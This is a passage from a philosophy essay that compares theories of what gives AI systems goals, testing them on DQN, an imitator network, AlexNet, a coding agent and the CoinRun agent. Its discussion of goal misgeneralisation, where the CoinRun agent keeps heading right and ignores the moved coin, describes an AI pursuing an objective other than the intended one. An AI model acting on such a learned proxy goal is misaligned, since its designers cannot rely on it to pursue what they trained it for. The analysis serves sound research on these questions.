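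To find out whether they were, Brown and Young tried to give each object a single score for each agent. The probability that the agent prefers object A to object B should then be:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose A over B and B over C about 73 per cent of the time each, and A over C about 88 per cent of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to some pairs and used them to predict others, and they correctly predicted which object in a pair the agents chose more often 90 per cent of the time. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences even about choices they had never been rewarded for.

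The agents also kept some preferences from the first stage of training, even when the second stage rewarded something else. An agent trained to find diamonds and then crosses may still prefer diamonds. This is a problem for applying to goals the view that only recent selection determines a system's function. The order of training could matter too, since an existing preference for one feature sometimes prevented a new preference from forming.

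Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from a description of the training stages, using a simple model of how the value of each feature changes. Millikan treated present organization only as evidence of purpose. For these agents, it is at least as natural to reverse this and say that a goal consists in what the agent is now disposed to pursue, and that training history is good evidence of it.

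### Six systems and four accounts

The table below applies each account to the same systems. "Learning history" means Butlin's theory, and the program column uses Mayr's 1974 definition.

| System | Learning history | Negative feedback | Program | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No goal, since it never learned | Yes, the set temperature | Yes, if a dial setting counts as a program | No |
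| AlexNet | No goal, only a function | No | Only in the loose sense in which a loaded die has one | No |
| DQN, after training | Yes, a high score | Yes, where it tracks a target such as a moving ball | Probably, since it contains estimates of future score | No |
| The imitator | No | The same as DQN | Unclear, since it may contain no such estimates | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, if reinforced on multi-step tasks | Yes, passing the tests | Yes, the one in the user's request | No |
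| OpenLife agent | It depends on its model's training and on what it learned from its notes | Sometimes, within a particular project | Partly, in its instructions and files | No, since people kept it running |

The feedback account can attribute many small goals to DQN more easily than one large one. A paddle that follows a ball has a target because the gap between them can shrink to zero, but a high score sets no fixed target because a higher one would always be better. Butlin's theory allows for goals that a system can approach but never reach.

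The program account is the only ahistorical account that might separate DQN from a perfect imitator. DQN chooses a move by estimating how much future reward each move will bring, whereas the imitator could reproduce the moves without estimating anything. If researchers examined both networks and found estimates of the score in only one, they would have a difference in how the systems work now that explains why it seems wrong to treat the two alike. But they might find that the imitator had learned to make the same estimates, because this was the easiest way to predict DQN's moves. In that case, Butlin would still have to deny that the imitator had goals.

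The self-maintenance account attributes goals to none of the six systems, because none of them maintains itself. Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", which may be a fair description. But the account doesn't help a developer understand why one agent runs past a coin and another stops for it, since it treats both agents the same way.

### How the accounts do on the five tests

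All four accounts can avoid attributing a goal to a marble in a bowl. Butlin's does so most easily, because a marble does not learn. The feedback account must add the requirement that a system have a part that detects error, and Mayr's needs a stricter definition of a program. But Butlin's theory may exclude too much. A spider can build its first web without having learned how, and although natural selection favoured web-building, it retained no information about what each movement led to. Butlin says it would count in favour of the theory if most animals were agents, but leaves the biological cases for later work.

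On Butlin's theory, the CoinRun agent's behavior can also count as a failure, while on the feedback account it does not. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the failure was the agent's own. The agent did badly by the standard that shaped it, but unlike a clumsy agent that tries to reach the coin and falls short, it was not trying to reach the coin. A theory that describes both agents simply as failing to get the coin misses this important difference.

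Butlin's theory assigns a system a definite goal. The chess network would aim at recorded wins, because its learning worked to increase reward and the scoring program rewarded recorded wins. The trouble is that the theory assigns every agent the goal of getting what was rewarded, even an agent that runs past the only source of reward. The feedback account leaves finer distinctions between goals open, but experimenters can settle some of them by moving the coin or removing the wall. On an organizational account, the most general goal would be survival, and none of the first five systems in the table works to survive.

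The accounts make different predictions about how the agent behaves when the coin is moved. If its goal were the coin, we would expect it to turn back, but it kept heading right, as we would expect if heading right were its goal. The full history predicts this behaviour better than a goal inferred from the reward does, because it includes how varied the training levels were. It can be used to predict which way of playing the agent would acquire, and therefore how it would behave.

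An outsider who can access and change the game can check for feedback. Checking Butlin's conditions requires training records, because without them nobody could tell DQN from a perfect imitator. Checking what program a network contains requires looking inside it, which is often difficult. Self-maintenance is the easiest to check in present AI systems, since it is usually clear who pays for the electricity and repairs the computers.

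### Shea's combined view

Perhaps goals need both a suitable history and a suitable pattern of present behaviour. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a view of this kind in 2018, though his subject was what makes something a representation. Shea's "task functions" normally meet two requirements:

- The outcome is robust, meaning that the system brings it about in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions.
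- The outcome is stabilised, meaning that the system produces it now because of the good results that producing it had before.

Natural selection can stabilise an outcome. Bees dance in many different circumstances, and selection preserved the dancing because hives whose bees dance collect more nectar. An outcome can also become stable through learning from feedback or by helping an organism persist. A review, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, illustrates persistence with earthworms, which make the soil more suitable for themselves by burrowing through it. Deliberate design can take the place of a stabilising history.

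Shea's theory thus includes selection, learning and something like self-maintenance. According to Butlin, Shea lists the processes that count rather than looking for a general definition of function that would exclude the leaking hose. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly. The two requirements usually occur together in nature, which is a reason to expect a single concept to cover both.

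A ball in a bowl robustly reaches the bottom, but nothing stabilised that outcome, so it meets only one of the two requirements for a task function. The same is often true of AI systems. The imitator robustly achieves high scores, but feedback stabilised its matching of DQN's moves rather than its scoring. It would have the task of scoring well only if the engineers' intentions gave it that task. AlexNet meets both requirements, since it labels many different pictures correctly and feedback preserved its way of doing so. Task functions are therefore not the same as goals in Butlin's sense, and someone who thinks that AlexNet pursues nothing would have to add a further condition.

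The CoinRun agent is a harder case for Shea's view. In training, reaching the end of the level and touching the coin were both robust outcomes, and both helped produce the reward that stabilised the agent's behaviour. Once the coin moves, only reaching the end is still robust. Whether the coin was part of the agent's task therefore depends on whether the relevant range of conditions includes levels where the coin is somewhere else. Millikan raised the same difficulty for theories based on present dispositions, and adding history to those theories has not removed it.

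### One question or several?

Two theories are rivals only if accepting one is a reason to reject the other. By this standard, much of the disagreement about the CoinRun agent disappears. The agent now heads right because doing so led to a coin and a reward in training. Its designers wanted it to collect the coin, and nothing that happens in the game is good or bad for it. These statements can all be true together, and each is useful for a different purpose. An engineer needs to know that the agent heads right to predict its next run, and why it does so to see that the training levels should vary more.

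Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation relies on two of these facts. They distinguish the "intended objective", the reward used in training, from the "behavioral objective", the one the agent now appears to pursue. The problem they describe is a difference between the two, so it would be hard to state in a theory that included only one of them.

Whether anything matters to a system is a further question. According to the teaching slides, Butlin accepts that some language agents represent their goals but doubts that they have desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man with a mental state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, although he sees no value in doing so. This state directs his behaviour towards an end, but he hardly seems to want that end. Butlin thinks that desires must also play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process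 that tends to make them fit together. Neither condition involves self-maintenance, so people who agree that goals are not enough for interests can still disagree about what else is required.

Butlin denies that the imitator has the goal of scoring well, while someone who relies on plasticity and persistence will say that it has that goal if DQN does. They could agree to use "goal" in two senses, but their disagreement would still matter when DQN makes a bad move and the imitator copies it. The copied move is a success by the standard that shaped the imitator, which is matching DQN, but a mistake by the standard that shaped DQN, which is scoring well.
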